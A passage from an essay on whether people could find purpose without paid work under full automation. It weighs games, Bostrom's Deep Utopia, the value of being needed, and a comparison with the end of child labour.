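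Danaher suggests that people without paid work could find purpose in games, in the broad sense of the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing one as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but then she would not be playing golf. A climber flown to the summit by helicopter has not climbed the mountain. Machines cannot make this kind of effort pointless, because the effort is part of the goal. Danaher includes virtual worlds, and argues that what happens in them can be real in the ways that matter, since players develop real skills and make real friends.

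Many people will feel that winning a game is a poor substitute for curing a patient. Suits shared some of this worry. Near the end of *The Grasshopper* (1978), his title character imagines a utopia where the only thing left to do is play games, and fears that most people could not bear living there unless they believed they were doing something useful.

But games can provide more of what a job gives than this objection suggests. An amateur football team has training on Tuesdays, team-mates, positions, exercise and a league to win, which covers all five of Jahoda's latent benefits. A good sports club could replace a workplace if her list is complete, but not if people also need to be useful.

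Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) extends the problem to a world where effort is unnecessary even for private ends. Under full automation, a woman who wants to be fit still has to exercise, and one who wants to speak Portuguese still has to study. Bostrom imagines a pill that could make her fit, a device that could write Portuguese into her brain, and robots that could raise her children better than she can. Her leisure would then lose much of its purpose too.

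Bostrom thinks a life without paid work could still be good. It could contain great pleasure and rich experience, activities done for their own sake, goals people set themselves, and obligations that come from tradition or other people. For example, if a man's grandmother wanted him to sing at her funeral, a machine with a better voice could not carry out her wish.

Full automation does not require any of these inventions, so people might live without jobs for a long time before they faced Bostrom's problem. But machines would be doing the research, so the inventions could come sooner than they would from human scientists.

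### The argument from being needed

Some people think hobbies and games leave out the most important thing about work, which is that other people need it. The philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog, for example, count social contribution among the goods of work. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. Many people's lives go well partly because others need what they do.
2. Others need what a person does only if they would be worse off without it.
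3. Under full automation, machines could do it at least as well, so nobody would be worse off if the person stopped.
4. A hobby does not make anyone need the person who pursues it.
5. So full automation would take away part of what makes many lives go well, and hobbies could not replace it.

Most workers are already replaceable, but they can still feel needed. If a nurse resigns, her hospital will usually find another, but she can feel needed because her patients need a nurse and nurses are people like her. Under full automation, patients would need no human nurse at all, which has never happened before.

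Friendship is a better reply, because it challenges the claim that machines could do everything one person does for another. Someone who loses a friend wants that friend back, not a replacement with better conversation, just as a child wants his own father. Defenders of the argument can answer that friends also lend money, mind children and drive one another to hospital, and often become close by doing so. If machines did all this, friends would depend on one another less. But being wanted may be enough. A host doesn't strictly need any of her guests, yet a guest whose absence would disappoint her has a good reason to go. The finding that volunteers gain most when they feel appreciated fits this view, though nobody seems to have tested whether appreciation still helps when people know their work is unnecessary.

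A job is one of the few ways to matter to other people without having to charm them. A shy or disagreeable bus driver gets hundreds of strangers to work every morning, and they need him whether or not they like him. Friendship is least able to replace this for people who have few friends.

People who care for relatives are directly needed, and much of this care might survive full automation for the same reason as friendship. Grandparents who occasionally look after grandchildren tend to have better mental health, but those who become the main carers often suffer from stress. The women of Marienthal were needed from morning to night and still longed to return to the factory. Being needed therefore isn't enough for a good life. Machines that took over the exhausting part of care could make the rest of it more rewarding.

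Some people are happy with projects of their own, such as restoring an old boat, which is a reason to doubt that being needed matters so much. Robert Skidelsky, Keynes's biographer, points out in Social Europe's *The good life after work* (2019) that the thinkers who looked forward to a life of leisure, such as Mill, Marx and Keynes, were all workaholics. They objected only to working for hire. But they were also exceptionally driven and expected their books to change the world. An ordinary person's project is easier to abandon on a bad day, because nobody is waiting for it. The unemployed men of Marienthal read less than before despite having plenty of free time, although poverty and worry may explain much of that.

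Groups can also create needs on purpose. A football team needs a goalkeeper, and the rules do not let it use a robot. If the goalkeeper stays in bed on match day, she lets down ten team-mates. Their disappointment is real even though the team needs her only because it chose to play football. This suggests that hobbies can make people needed, at least when people pursue them together.

The argument is therefore strongest when limited to people's usefulness to strangers. Full automation would end most of that usefulness, but people would still matter to their friends, families and team-mates. People with few close ties would lose most, and they are also the least likely to belong to a group such as a choir or football team.

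### What replaced child labour

Barnett and colleagues, whose company Mechanize wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible, compare the end of work with the end of child labour. In farming societies, children as young as five helped support their families. Machines made families richer, parents stopped sending their children to work, and governments outlawed most child labour and built schools. People now think of childhood as a time for learning and play. Barnett and colleagues expect a similar change for adults and suggest that future laws may treat human labour as superfluous or even inhumane.

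The comparison shows how much attitudes to work can change. People no longer think less of an eight-year-old for not having a job, and few children that age feel useless without one. It also suggests that people who lose their jobs to machines may find the change much harder than their grandchildren will, because their grandchildren will have grown up with different expectations.

But parents took their children out of work because they could afford to and thought it was better for the children. Adults under full automation might stop working because nobody would pay them enough to live on, and people who stop against their will tend to do badly. Many adults also like their jobs, as the lottery winners did, and a law against human labour would take away even the choice to keep working.

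The biggest difference is that children who stopped working went to school rather than into leisure. School gives them a timetable, classmates, tasks and teachers who notice when they are absent. It also prepares them for adult life, in which other people will need what they have learned. Barnett and colleagues imagine adults educating themselves, playing games, socialising, solving puzzles and travelling. All of these can be worthwhile, but no institution would expect anyone to turn up for them, and they would not prepare anyone for a job.
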